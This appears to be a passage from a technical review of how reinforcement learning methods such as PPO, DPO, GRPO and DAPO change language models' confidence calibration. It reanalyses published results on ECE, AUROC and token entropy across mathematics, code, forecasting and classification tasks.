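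Leng and colleagues' results only weakly support their claim that ordinary PPO raised ECE and lowered AUROC. Across 24 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, ECE rose in 11 and fell in 13, while AUROC fell in 15. Many of the changes are also smaller than the noise. With GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the standard error of ECE is about 1.4 percentage points when accuracy is near 50% and confidence is nearly constant. Mistral's ECE on GSM8K with chain-of-thought rose by 0.3 percentage points, from 0.412 to 0.415.

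Stated confidence seems to have risen slightly, by about one percentage point in each row, but accuracy rose by 2.7 points on average, so ECE fell overall. The invented models B and C show the same pattern. Plots of two other pairs of released models also show that the tuned versions gave the highest scores more often, while the versions with only supervised fine-tuning spread their scores more widely.

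The reward model's bias had a much clearer effect on Llama when the training prompts asked for confidence. On GSM8K with direct answers, the Llama model trained this way had an accuracy of 0.1046, an ECE of 0.8954 and an AUROC of 0.5. Accuracy and ECE add up to exactly 1, so the model must have stated the maximum confidence of 10 for every answer, although about nine in ten were wrong. Mistral changed much less, but Leng and colleagues trained it with a fifth of Llama's learning rate and five times its KL coefficient, and both settings limit how much training can change a model.

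These results suggest that a biased reward model can train a language model to state maximum confidence if the responses it scores include a confidence number. They explain the small rise under ordinary PPO less well, because few of the responses scored there would include one. A preference for an assertive tone might have carried over to the numbers, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The confidence scores also may not reflect confidence in correctness alone, because the prompts asked for confidence in "the accuracy or helpfulness" of the response. A model could reasonably rate a wrong but clear explanation as helpful. Scores would have been easier to compare with accuracy if the prompts had asked for the probability of being correct.

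The effect of DPO also depends on how one measures confidence. Leng and colleagues compared the stated confidence of a Mistral-7B model after supervised fine-tuning with that of a DPO version. ECE rose in six of twelve comparisons and fell in the other six. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, which measured agreement in meaning between sampled answers, DPO made a Mistral-7B model significantly miscalibrated. The two papers used different tuned versions of Mistral-7B, which may also explain some of the difference. Still, these results are a reason not to treat a finding about stated confidence as a finding about the model's probabilities, or the reverse.

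### Longer reasoning or reinforcement learning

Developers train reasoning models, often with RLVR, to write long chains of reasoning before answering. Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that these models state their confidence more accurately than non-reasoning models do, while Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, reported mixed results. Comparing the two kinds of model can't by itself show why they differ, because reasoning models are trained differently and also write more before they give a confidence number.

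Leng and colleagues tested the same models with and without chain-of-thought, before and after PPO, so their results roughly separate the two factors. These are the figures for Llama-3-8B on GSM8K.

| Llama-3-8B on GSM8K | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO, direct | 12.2% | 0.861 | 0.983 | 0.518 |
| Before PPO, chain-of-thought | 54.8% | 0.437 | 0.985 | 0.514 |
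| After PPO, direct | 11.0% | 0.884 | 0.994 | 0.502 |
| After PPO, chain-of-thought | 73.9% | 0.257 | 0.996 | 0.523 |

Chain-of-thought cut ECE by about half before PPO and by more than two thirds after it. PPO lowered ECE only when the model wrote out its reasoning. Nearly all of this improvement came from higher accuracy on the arithmetic problems. In all four cases, the model's stated confidence stayed close to 1 and AUROC stayed close to 0.5, so its confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

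Where reasoning doesn't raise accuracy, ECE hardly changes. On SciQ, the same model before PPO had an ECE of 0.093 with direct answers and 0.094 with chain-of-thought, and its accuracy was slightly lower with chain-of-thought. Tian and colleagues also concluded that chain-of-thought doesn't improve stated confidence. When ChatGPT answered first and gave its confidence in a second message, adding chain-of-thought lowered ECE on SciQ only from 0.340 to 0.323. Most of their questions test recall of facts, so reasoning could add little.

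These experiments are limited evidence about reasoning models. Leng and colleagues allowed at most 256 tokens for chain-of-thought, which leaves little room to try a second method or check a result. They also used reward models trained on preferences, not a checker. Longer reasoning might let a model compare several attempts and lower its stated confidence when they disagree. If so, AUROC should rise along with accuracy, and the model's confidence in its wrong answers should fall.

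Longer reasoning could also have the opposite effect on confidence estimated from sampled answers. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* predicts that chain-of-thought can break the calibration of a base model. Its theory links good calibration to whether the model can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how often it will give each answer. The paper suggests testing this by training a small add-on to make that prediction. The prediction may be easy for a trivia question, but it is presumably much harder when the answer depends on a long calculation the model has not yet done.

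Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, also calculates released models' calibration errors from their stated confidence. These errors aren't comparable with GPT-4's 0.074, which comes from the probabilities of answer letters. Comparisons between generations of models also need care, because a rise in accuracy alone can lower an overconfident model's calibration error.

A fairer test of reinforcement learning would take one model before and after training and limit both versions to the same number of reasoning tokens. It would then compare their average confidence in wrong answers and their AUROC on the same questions. Repeating the test at several limits would show how much of any improvement comes from the extra reasoning.

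## Training runs on mathematics and code

Several research groups have measured the same model's confidence before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. This isolates the effect of reinforcement learning better than comparing released models does. Token probabilities usually rose, and expected calibration error (ECE) usually fell because accuracy rose faster than confidence. The evidence is mixed on whether confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

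### Log probabilities before and after GRPO

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. The model wrote 16 answers of up to 4,096 tokens to each problem. They plotted the mean log probabilities of right and wrong answers separately, before and after training. Right answers had higher log probabilities on average before training. After training, the log probabilities of both groups were higher, and the gap between them was smaller.

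Jin and colleagues repeated the run with an extra term in the objective, α × entropy. A positive α rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens, and a negative α rewards it for concentrating its probability on fewer. Overconfidence was worst at α = −0.001, followed by 0 (ordinary GRPO), 0.001 and 0.002. The drop in entropy followed a similar order, so they suggest that entropy loss is linked to miscalibration.

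Part of this link follows from the definition of entropy. When a model samples a token from its full distribution at temperature 1, the token's expected log probability equals the negative of the entropy. Jin and colleagues sampled their test answers this way, so the average log probability across right and wrong answers together must rise when entropy on those answers falls. On training problems, entropy fell from 0.366 to 0.118, which corresponds to a rise in the geometric mean token probability from about 0.69 to 0.89.

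The gap may have narrowed through simple compression, which would leave the order of the answers unchanged. An entropy of 0.118 puts the average log probability about three times closer to zero than before, so some narrowing is expected, though it does not follow by definition. Jin and colleagues interpret the narrower gap as a loss of discriminability, but distinguishing that from compression would require an AUROC for each model.

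### Similar accuracy at very different entropies

Their other runs show that a model can gain the same accuracy without becoming sharper. Accuracy in the table below is an average over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column, exp(−entropy), is a rough estimate of the geometric mean token probability, not a published measurement.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Accuracy | Final entropy | Estimated token probability |
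|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 0.366 | 0.69 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 44.1% | 0.118 | 0.89 |
| The same, with only 616 similar problems | 45.1% | 0.024 | 0.98 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 45.0% | 0.018 | 0.98 |
| Four updates, adaptive entropy bonus | 45.4% | 0.309 | 0.73 |
| DAPO, four updates per batch | 44.0% | 0.479 | 0.62 |

The adaptive bonus increases α while entropy is below its starting value and decreases it otherwise. Among other changes, DAPO raises GRPO's upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, which lets rare tokens gain more probability from each batch. Accuracy more than doubled in the DAPO run, but the estimated token probability was lower at the end than before training. So rewarding correct answers doesn't necessarily raise token probabilities, at least over a run of this length. Jin and colleagues did not plot right and wrong answers separately for this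 run, so it is unclear whether the two groups were easier to tell apart.

The accuracies come from the checkpoint that did best on AIME 2025 and the entropies from the end of training, so they may come from slightly different models. Sharpness also seemed to help on code, which was not in the training data. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, GRPO with four updates solved 12.4%, compared with 7.4% for DAPO and 6.3% for the adaptive bonus. All the tests used temperature 1. At that temperature, a less sharp model picks improbable tokens more often, and one bad token can break a program, so a lower temperature might reduce the difference.

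Strong sharpening can leave more hard problems unsolved, as it did in the run with four updates per batch. Average accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.8% to 72.1%, but the number of problems that the model never solved in 64 attempts rose from 22 to 46. With one update per batch, that number fell to 16. On the additional unsolved problems, drawing more samples would rarely produce a right answer to contradict the wrong ones. If the wrong answers also agreed with one another, confidence measured by agreement would be high, but they may not have agreed.

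Jin and colleagues also tested the covariance account of entropy loss. They recorded the change in entropy and the covariance between log probability and advantage during training, and found only small rank correlations between the two. They attribute this to the theory's assumption of plain gradient descent, since they used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the update to each parameter. The account may still predict the overall direction correctly, but it predicts individual steps poorly.

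### Llama trained without positive advantages

The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GRPO raised the log probabilities of both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them, although the average remained higher for right answers. Jin and colleagues chose this instruction-tuned version because the pretrained model often repeated itself endlessly during training.

Two further runs used only some of the tokens for training. Using only tokens with non-negative advantages made the gap even smaller than under ordinary GRPO. Using only tokens with non-positive advantages left a larger gap than GRPO, but the log probabilities of both right and wrong answers still rose, even though a negative advantage lowers the probability of the token that the model sampled.

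It is possible because lowering the probability of one token raises the others. Take the earlier example of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, where 70% of answers continuing with the first are right and 20% of those continuing with the second. Overall accuracy is 60%, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.6 if we don't divide by the standard deviation. Counting only wrong answers, the average advantage is 0.3 × (−0.6) = −0.18 for the first token and 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.48 for the second, and the average over both is −0.24. The basic gradient changes the logits by

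- first token: 0.8 × (−0.18 + 0.24) = +0.048
- second token: 0.2 × (−0.48 + 0.24) = −0.048

The full update, which also uses the right answers, changes them by +0.08 and −0.08. So in this example, penalising wrong answers alone produces more than half of the sharpening.

However, the Llama run with non-positive advantages ended with an entropy of 2.18, which corresponds to a token probability of only 0.11, so its answers could hardly have been more probable then than before training. The plot probably shows an earlier checkpoint, because Jin and colleagues selected checkpoints by accuracy on MATH-500 and this run's entropy fluctuated widely. The result is therefore better evidence that confidence can rise under negative advantages than that it will stay high.

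### Qwen3-8B on five mathematics benchmarks

Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, with its thinking mode switched off, for about 120 steps on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems. This table shows their results before and after training, with confidence measured from token probabilities. AMC is the American Mathematics Competitions, which are easier than AIME.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
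|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.7% → 90.4% | 0.075 → 0.054 | 0.922 → 0.958 | 0.743 → 0.726 |
| AIME 2024 | 27.5% → 42.5% | 0.461 → 0.370 | 0.736 → 0.795 | 0.750 → 0.736 |
| AIME 2025 | 20.0% → 29.2% | 0.486 → 0.469 | 0.686 → 0.761 | 0.796 → 0.742 |
| AMC 2023 | 63.2% → 76.1% | 0.204 → 0.160 | 0.836 → 0.921 | 0.832 → 0.850 |
| AMC 2024 | 49.4% → 63.9% | 0.329 → 0.264 | 0.823 → 0.903 | 0.759 → 0.693 |
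| Average | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.263 | 0.801 → 0.868 | 0.776 → 0.749 |

Two of these averages differ from the published ones. The paper gives an average ECE of 0.248 after training and an average AUROC of 0.796 before it, but its benchmark results average 0.263 and 0.776. The 0.796 may be a copying error, since it is also the AUROC on AIME 2025. With the corrected figures, AUROC fell by 0.027, about half the drop in the published averages.

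ECE fell on all five benchmarks, as it did between the invented models B and C, but confidence probably rose on all of them. On average, accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points and ECE fell by 4.8, so their sum, which is the upper limit on mean confidence, rose by 6.7 points. Confidence in wrong answers may also have risen, but confirming this would require the average confidence in those answers.

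Ma and colleagues claim that overconfidence worsened because positive calibration error (PCE) rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on average. They report these figures as results on AIME 2024, but their table lists 0.431 and 0.505 for that benchmark. PCE exceeds ECE on all five benchmarks after training, perhaps because they averaged only over the answers in overconfident bins. If so, the rise would mean that the overconfident answers became more overconfident, even as the average error over all answers fell. At most 73% of the AIME 2024 answers (ECE divided by PCE, or 0.370/0.505) would then be in overconfident bins after training.

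The fall in AUROC may be noise. AUROC fell on four benchmarks and rose on one, and the largest fall was 0.066. On AIME 2025, the standard error of each AUROC is about 0.06 under a standard approximation that treats all 120 answers as independent. The answers are four attempts at each of 30 problems, which carry less information than 120 independent answers, so the true error is probably larger.

The model's stated confidence lost more of its ability to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones than its token probabilities did. Its AUROC fell on every benchmark, from 0.609 to 0.532 on average, which is only slightly better than guessing. As accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4%, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372 and its PCE fell from 0.426 to 0.363, whereas PCE rose for token probabilities. The GRPO training prompts did not ask for a confidence, so the reward gave the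 model no incentive to keep its stated confidence informative.

### The confidence figures for Qwen3-8B

In Ma and colleagues' plot, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. As earlier sections showed, the final value fits neither their product formula nor their ECE. The starting value also conflicts with their table if it describes AIME 2024, as the paper's text implies. ECE before training should then have been at least 0.88 − 0.275 = 0.605, but the table gives 0.461.

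The appendix doesn't resolve this. It describes token confidence as a sequence probability computed by "aggregating token-level log-probabilities", which could mean adding or averaging them. The model's answers averaged 1,034 tokens before training and 1,300 after, which makes a product of token probabilities implausible. An average per token fits better, and the entropy of Jin and colleagues' run with four updates also implies 0.98.

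The sampling settings could also have raised the values. In the evaluation, the model sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 80% of the probability. If the software computed probabilities after this cut, any token with a probability above 0.8 would have counted as 1. But this can't make the product formula fit the values either. If just 50 tokens in a long answer had a probability of 0.8 after the cut and the rest had 1, the product would be about 0.00001.

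The same plot shows the variance of confidence falling from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the standard deviation fell from about 0.08 to 0.03. AUROC changed little over the same training. If both results describe the same scores, the scores seem to have moved closer together while mostly keeping their ranking.

Confidence rose even though Ma and colleagues used DAPO's higher clipping limit of 28%, which prevented entropy from collapsing in Jin and colleagues' experiments with four updates per batch. Ma and colleagues may have made fewer updates per batch, which could explain the difference because clipping has no effect with a single update.

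### Better ranking on code

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for about 90 steps on programming problems. They tested it on two versions of LiveCodeBench and on HumanEval+, a set of short Python tasks with extra tests.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 22.8% → 32.0% | 0.482 → 0.393 | 0.478 → 0.522 | 0.634 → 0.693 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 19.6% → 27.8% | 0.458 → 0.386 | 0.397 → 0.411 | 0.659 → 0.788 |
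| HumanEval+ | 90.2% → 94.4% | 0.077 → 0.083 | 0.068 → 0.083 | 0.802 → 0.821 |

AUROC rose on all three benchmarks, from 0.698 to 0.767 on average, so reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not always make confidence worse at ranking answers. Ma and colleagues pooled answers to different problems, so some of the improvement may come from better separating easy problems from hard ones.

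Ma and colleagues don't name the source of confidence in their table for code, but it was probably token probabilities. Their mathematics results include a separate confidence predictor that leaves the GRPO model's answers unchanged. The predictor's accuracies match GRPO's in the token-probability results but not in the stated-confidence results, because asking the model to state its confidence changed its answers. In the code results, the predictor's accuracies again match GRPO's, which suggests that the prompts didn't ask for a confidence.

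On LiveCodeBench, ECE fell almost entirely because accuracy rose. The sum of accuracy and ECE went from 0.710 to 0.713 on version 5 and from 0.654 to 0.664 on version 6, so mean confidence may hardly have changed.

On HumanEval+, PCE and ECE are both 0.083 after training. Under the printed formulas, this means that no bin is underconfident, so mean confidence would be accuracy plus ECE, or 0.944 + 0.083 = 1.027, which is impossible because confidence cannot exceed 1. The figures are possible if PCE is the average gap among answers in overconfident bins and some other bins are underconfident, which supports the explanation suggested for the mathematics results.

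### Calibration error in other models

Ma and colleagues repeated the mathematics experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. GRPO lowered ECE in nine of ten comparisons and raised it in one, from 0.710 to 0.731 for Llama on AIME 2024. When the token-probability results for Qwen3-8B on mathematics and the three code benchmarks are included, ECE fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. The claim by Ma and colleagues that RLVR causes "calibration degeneration" therefore doesn't hold for the measure they report most often. Sahoo used GRPO to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers and found no significant change in ECE.

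Llama's result on AIME 2025 suggests that its confidence fell slightly. The model solved none of the problems before training, so its ECE of 0.645 must equal its mean confidence. After training, accuracy was 4.4% and ECE was 0.582, which puts mean confidence at 0.626 or lower. The change is small, the benchmark has only 30 problems, and the paper doesn't name the source of confidence for these models either, but the result is still a reason not to assume that confidence rises on every benchmark.

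Reported accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before further training also varies widely between papers. Ma and colleagues report 21.4% on MATH, while on MATH-500 Jin and colleagues report 38.5% and Sun and colleagues 46.8%. The difference probably comes from prompts, sampling settings or how the evaluation extracted final answers. If a checker marks some correct answers wrong, a model will look more overconfident than it is. Training may then lower ECE partly by teaching the model to write its answers in the expected format.

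### Ranking answers to the same question

The clearest evidence that GRPO harms ranking comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 600 steps and Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 400, on 20,000 problems from DeepScaleR. They used perplexity as the confidence score and measured how well it separated right from wrong answers to the same question, using AUROC averaged over questions on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. AUROC declined gradually during GRPO training while accuracy improved.

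AUROC also declined under Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which compares the old and new probabilities of an entire answer instead of those of each token. GRPO's token-by-token clipping is therefore unlikely to be the only cause. Both algorithms compute advantages from rewards alone, which Wang and colleagues blame for the decline. Their experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't rule out others, because the two algorithms also share training data and starting models.

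At the end of GRPO training, AUROC on AIME 2025 was 0.63 for the 1.5B model and 0.54 for the 7B model, so a right answer had lower perplexity than a wrong answer to the same question in 63% and 54% of pairs, respectively. Perplexity had become a weak guide to correctness, and for the 7B model on AIME 2025 it was almost no guide. The paper's abstract says that "incorrect responses yield lower perplexity than correct ones", which may be true for some questions but was not generally true for either model.

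These averages rest on few questions, because AIME 2025 has 30 problems and a problem counts only if the model gave both right and wrong answers to it. When Jin and colleagues trained the same 7B model with GRPO and one update per batch, it solved 15 of the 30 at least once in 64 attempts. Wang and colleagues sampled only 16 answers per problem, so they probably had fewer usable problems. With 15 usable problems and between 2 and 4 right answers to each, the standard error would be about 0.04 to 0.06 if perplexity carried no information. A value of 0.63 is therefore probably distinguishable from 0.5, but 0.54 isn't. The decline is more convincing than either final value because it also appeared on AIME 2024 and with GSPO.

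These results are compatible with the higher AUROCs that Ma and colleagues found on mathematics, because their pooled measure also rises when a model is more confident on easy questions than on hard ones. GRPO might leave a model able to signal which questions are hard while making it worse at picking the right answer from several attempts. The two papers used different models and training settings, though, so testing this requires computing both measures on the same run.

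### Differences between model families

The effect may also depend on the model family. In the plots by Sun and colleagues described earlier, right and wrong answers overlapped far more in Llama-3.1-8B and OctoThinker-8B than in Qwen2.5-7B. These plots show only trained models, so the overlap could have existed before training. Sun and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on a different set of problems from the other two models because its initial reasoning was weaker.

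Accuracy may explain some of the overlap. After training, Qwen solved an average of 12.2% of AIME 2024 problems, compared with 4.9% for OctoThinker and 6.1% for Llama. Sun and colleagues found that when the two weaker models answered MATH-500 problems correctly, they often did so through invented steps or by luck. Such solutions resemble wrong ones except in the final number, so their token probabilities are probably similar too.

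Sun and colleagues found that separation, measured by the silhouette coefficient S, increased during training, though only marginally for Llama and OctoThinker under ordinary DAPO. Across models and training stages, S correlated with accuracy on AIME 2024 (correlation 0.815). They interpret this as evidence that better separation causes better performance.

This correlation need not conflict with the decline in AUROC that Wang and colleagues observed. S can rise simply because accuracy rises, and it does not depend on which group has the higher probabilities. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about ranking, and even weaker evidence that separation improves accuracy.

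The algorithm may also matter. When Jin and colleagues compared DAPO and GRPO with four updates per batch, DAPO kept entropy much higher, so Sun and colleagues' models may have sharpened less than Wang and colleagues' models. To separate the effect of the model family from that of the algorithm, one could train one Qwen model and one Llama model with each algorithm on the same problems and measure within-question AUROC before and after.

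## Experiments with known probabilities and fixed answer choices

It is impossible to say exactly how confident a model should be in a particular solution to a mathematics problem, and evaluators must combine hundreds of token probabilities into one number. Simpler tasks avoid these difficulties. If a model predicts random events that happen 70% of the time, its confidence that one will happen should be 0.7. If its answer is a single token from a fixed list, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe", the probability of that token can serve as the confidence, and differences in wording and length don't affect the measurement.

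### Forecasting random outcomes

For a forecasting task with known rates, Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, created 10,000 artificial yes-or-no questions and randomly assigned each to one of 20 categories. Each category had its own rate of "yes" answers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Their "language model" was a table of adjustable parameters. For each category, these parameters set the probabilities of 99 tokens, which stood for the predictions 0.01 to 0.99. The model sampled one token, and its reward was the log of the probability that this prediction gave to the observed answer. A prediction of 0.9 gets a reward of ln 0.9 = −0.11 if the answer is yes and ln 0.1 = −2.30 if it is no. On average, the reward is highest when the prediction equals the true rate.

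They compared ordinary GRPO with a version that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, with PPO, and with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other answers in the group. They then repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B on data from gene experiments. AUROC here is the chance that a random question whose correct answer is "yes" gets a higher prediction than a random question whose correct answer is "no".

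| Algorithm | ECE, artificial task | ECE, gene task | AUROC, artificial task | AUROC, gene task | Accuracy, artificial task | Accuracy, gene task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO, no division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

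On the artificial task, GRPO predicted 0.99 for every category with a rate above one half and 0.01 for every category with a rate below it. With uniformly drawn rates, the likelier answer is right about 75% of the time, which explains the ECE of 0.24 (0.99 − 0.75). AUROC fell because two distinct values can't rank 20 categories. Rescaling the predictions afterwards could lower the ECE but not recover the lost ranking.

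RLOO's advantages are a constant multiple of those in GRPO without the division, so the two should match closely. PPO is a more independent check. Clipping doesn't seem to matter, since GRPO's ECE stayed at 0.239 with either one or ten updates per batch, even when the clipping limit was as tight as 0.1%.

The gene task uses published CRISPR experiments that turned down the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time. The model estimates the chance, from 1% to 99%, that turning down a given gene strongly affects a given pattern of gene activity. Half of the examples are strong effects and the other half are among the clearest cases of no effect, so much of the uncertainty probably comes from gaps in the model's knowledge of the genes. This makes the task more like ordinary question answering. But the true rates are unknown, so one can only group predictions into bins and compare them with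 outcomes.

Bereket and Leskovec measured the 0.292 for GRPO at a late checkpoint because they wanted to see what the algorithm converges to. GRPO's reward on validation data had begun to fall early in the run, so the figure may overstate the harm for a developer who stops training early.

### How the division favours extreme predictions

The cause is easiest to see with two predictions in a group. Suppose the true rate is 0.7 and the model samples 0.7 and 0.9. Both predictions face the same outcome. If the answer is yes, their rewards are −0.357 and −0.105, so 0.9 is above the group's mean by 0.126. If the answer is no, the rewards are −1.204 and −2.303, and 0.9 is below the mean by 0.549. Without the division, the expected advantage of 0.9 is

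0.7 × 0.126 − 0.3 × 0.549 = −0.077

Training therefore favours 0.7, as it should. The loss from a "no" is less frequent than the gain from a "yes" but more than four times as large.

With two samples, the standard deviation is half the difference between the rewards, so dividing by it turns every advantage into +1 or −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also points out that only the sign of the difference survives. The expected advantage of 0.9 becomes

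0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4

Training now favours 0.9. If it compared 0.9 with 0.99, then 0.99 would have the same advantage of +0.4, so the prediction would keep rising to the highest available value. The division causes this by removing the size of the reward, which would otherwise penalise overconfidence.

In larger groups some of that size survives. Let r(x, yes) and r(x, no) be the rewards for prediction x, let μ be the average reward over the model's predictions for each outcome, and let σ be the corresponding standard deviation. If the true rate is p, Bereket and Leskovec show that the expected advantage is approximately

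p × (r(x, yes) − μ_yes)/σ_yes + (1 − p) × (r(x, no) − μ_no)/σ_no

Without the division, both σ's drop out, and the result is the true advantage times (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. That factor is the same for every prediction, so it doesn't change which prediction training favours. Dividing by the σ's does change this, because they depend on the outcome.

If the model's predictions cluster tightly around m with standard deviation s, then σ_yes is about s/m, because the slope of ln x is 1/x, and σ_no is likewise about s/(1 − m). Their ratio, σ_no/σ_yes, is m/(1 − m), which is 2.3 at m = 0.7 and 19 at m = 0.95. As the predictions become more extreme, the division further shrinks the penalty that a "no" should bring.

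In this case, dividing by the σ's has the same effect as training on a false rate whose odds are the true odds multiplied by m/(1 − m). With a true rate of 0.7 and predictions around 0.7, the false rate is 0.84. Once the predictions reach 0.84, the false rate rises to 0.93, and so on. This feedback occurs at every true rate except exactly one half.

The bias is absent at the start if the model gives all predictions equal probability, since the rewards then vary equally for both outcomes. Bereket and Leskovec confirmed this by simulating groups of 1,000 predictions at a true rate of 0.7. GRPO's estimates were close to the true advantages for a uniform model, but were biased towards overconfident predictions once the model concentrated near 0.7, and more strongly so when the model was already overconfident. They found the same pattern with the Brier score as the reward. The two-prediction argument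 applies there too, because it requires only that a higher prediction scores better after a "yes" and worse after a "no".

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes. In large groups, the division pushes the model's probabilities toward values proportional to q(k)/σ_k, where q(k) is the true probability of outcome k and σ_k is the standard deviation of the rewards when k happens. With several outcomes, this can also flatten the probabilities or shift probability from one outcome to another, so it doesn't always cause overconfidence.

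They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search dated news and forecast real events, with and without the division, under both the Brier score and the log score. The division made both scores progressively worse but left accuracy about the same. Most of the damage was to calibration, with predictions that were too extreme. This is useful support because the events were real and the model was much larger than Qwen3-4B.

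### Rewards for correctness alone

Removing the division works here because the reward already scores the stated probability. It would not work the same way with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, because that reward does not depend on the stated probability.

In that setting, dividing by the standard deviation doesn't cause the same bias. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the standard deviation for a group of G answers, k of them right, as √(k(G − k))/G, which stays the same if the right and wrong answers are swapped. Suppose a model predicts a biased coin and 6 of its 8 answers are "heads". The standard deviation is 0.433 whether the coin lands heads or tails, so both outcomes keep their proper weight. The model still drifts towards always answering "heads", as in the earlier coin example.

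The division then affects only how much each question counts, giving more weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. This seems to matter little for accuracy. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 23.4% on four competition benchmarks with the division and 23.5% without it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also reports nearly identical accuracy. When Wang and colleagues left the division out of their GRPO runs on mathematics, confidence still became worse at ranking answers.

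### One label after a chain of reasoning

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) studied answers that consist of one label. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 500 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, and separately on 500 messages from OpenAI Moderation, which the model had to label "Safe" or "Unsafe". They measured confidence as the probability of the label token. They also tested each model on a related dataset it had not trained on (OpenBookQA for the questions and XSTest for the messages).

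The table shows their results averaged over the three model sizes. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE, both in percent. The last column is for a corrected version of GRPO, described below.

| Dataset | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | Corrected GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 75.0 / 22.6 | 76.3 / 7.4 | 79.8 / 18.7 | 78.4 / 13.1 |
| OpenBookQA (new) | 86.3 / 12.3 | 86.9 / 4.6 | 91.1 / 7.7 | 92.5 / 3.0 |
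| OpenAI Moderation | 79.4 / 19.3 | 86.5 / 4.2 | 88.5 / 11.3 | 88.9 / 7.6 |
| XSTest (new) | 79.8 / 18.9 | 83.0 / 9.0 | 84.6 / 15.3 | 85.4 / 10.3 |

GRPO lowered ECE on all four datasets, but only because accuracy rose. The models gave nearly every label a probability close to 1 both before and after training. For the smallest model on OpenAI Moderation, accuracy and ECE after GRPO add up to 100.0%, which implies an average confidence of almost exactly 1.

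Supervised fine-tuning produced much better calibration and slightly lower accuracy. It kept part of its advantage on the new datasets, although its average ECE more than doubled from OpenAI Moderation to XSTest. On OpenBookQA, ECE fell for supervised fine-tuning and the other methods alike, probably because the questions are easier. The new datasets are fairly mild shifts, since the task format stays the same.

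The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the fine-tuned models gave a label immediately while the GRPO models reasoned first, and reasoning may by itself push the label's probability towards 1. A fairer test would also train a model with GRPO to answer without reasoning. Yaldiz and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint on the test set, which probably makes all the trained models look better than they are.

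### Copying the conclusion

Two of their experiments suggest why the label's probability is so high. They first sampled 64 answers to each training question from the models before training. Depending on the model and dataset, between 94.6% and 99.9% of the labels had a probability above 0.99, whether right or wrong. They conclude that reinforcement learning can't improve calibration because there are almost no answers with a lower label probability for it to reinforce.

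That conclusion overstates the importance of the missing answers. A reward for correctness ignores confidence, so it wouldn't favour calibrated answers even if the model produced plenty of them. Yaldiz and colleagues argue similarly in an appendix that training would raise a calibrated confidence of 0.7 whenever the label is right.

In their other experiment, they took a question that a model had answered with near certainty and replaced its reasoning with reasoning from a different question that had led to another label. The model switched to the other label between 92% and 100% of the time, and again gave it a probability close to 1. So the model seems to copy its label from the conclusion of the text before it, even when that text is about something else.

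This is good evidence that the label's probability carries little information about whether the answer is right, but it doesn't show that the model lacks that information. If the reasoning ends with "so the message is unsafe", the next token is almost certain to be "Unsafe". The probability of a label given only the question is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written. If 40 of 64 samples end in "Safe" and 24 in "Unsafe", each with probability 0.99, that average is about 0.62 for "Safe". Yaldiz and colleagues don't report how often the 64 samples disagreed, which would have shown how much uncertainty the probability of a single label leaves out.

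### Training the label token separately

The correction removes the label token from the GRPO update and gives it a separate loss. This loss pushes the label's probability towards 1 if the label is right, and pushes the probabilities of all the options towards equality if it is wrong. Lowering the wrong label's probability below that of the other options could make the model output a different label that contradicts its reasoning.

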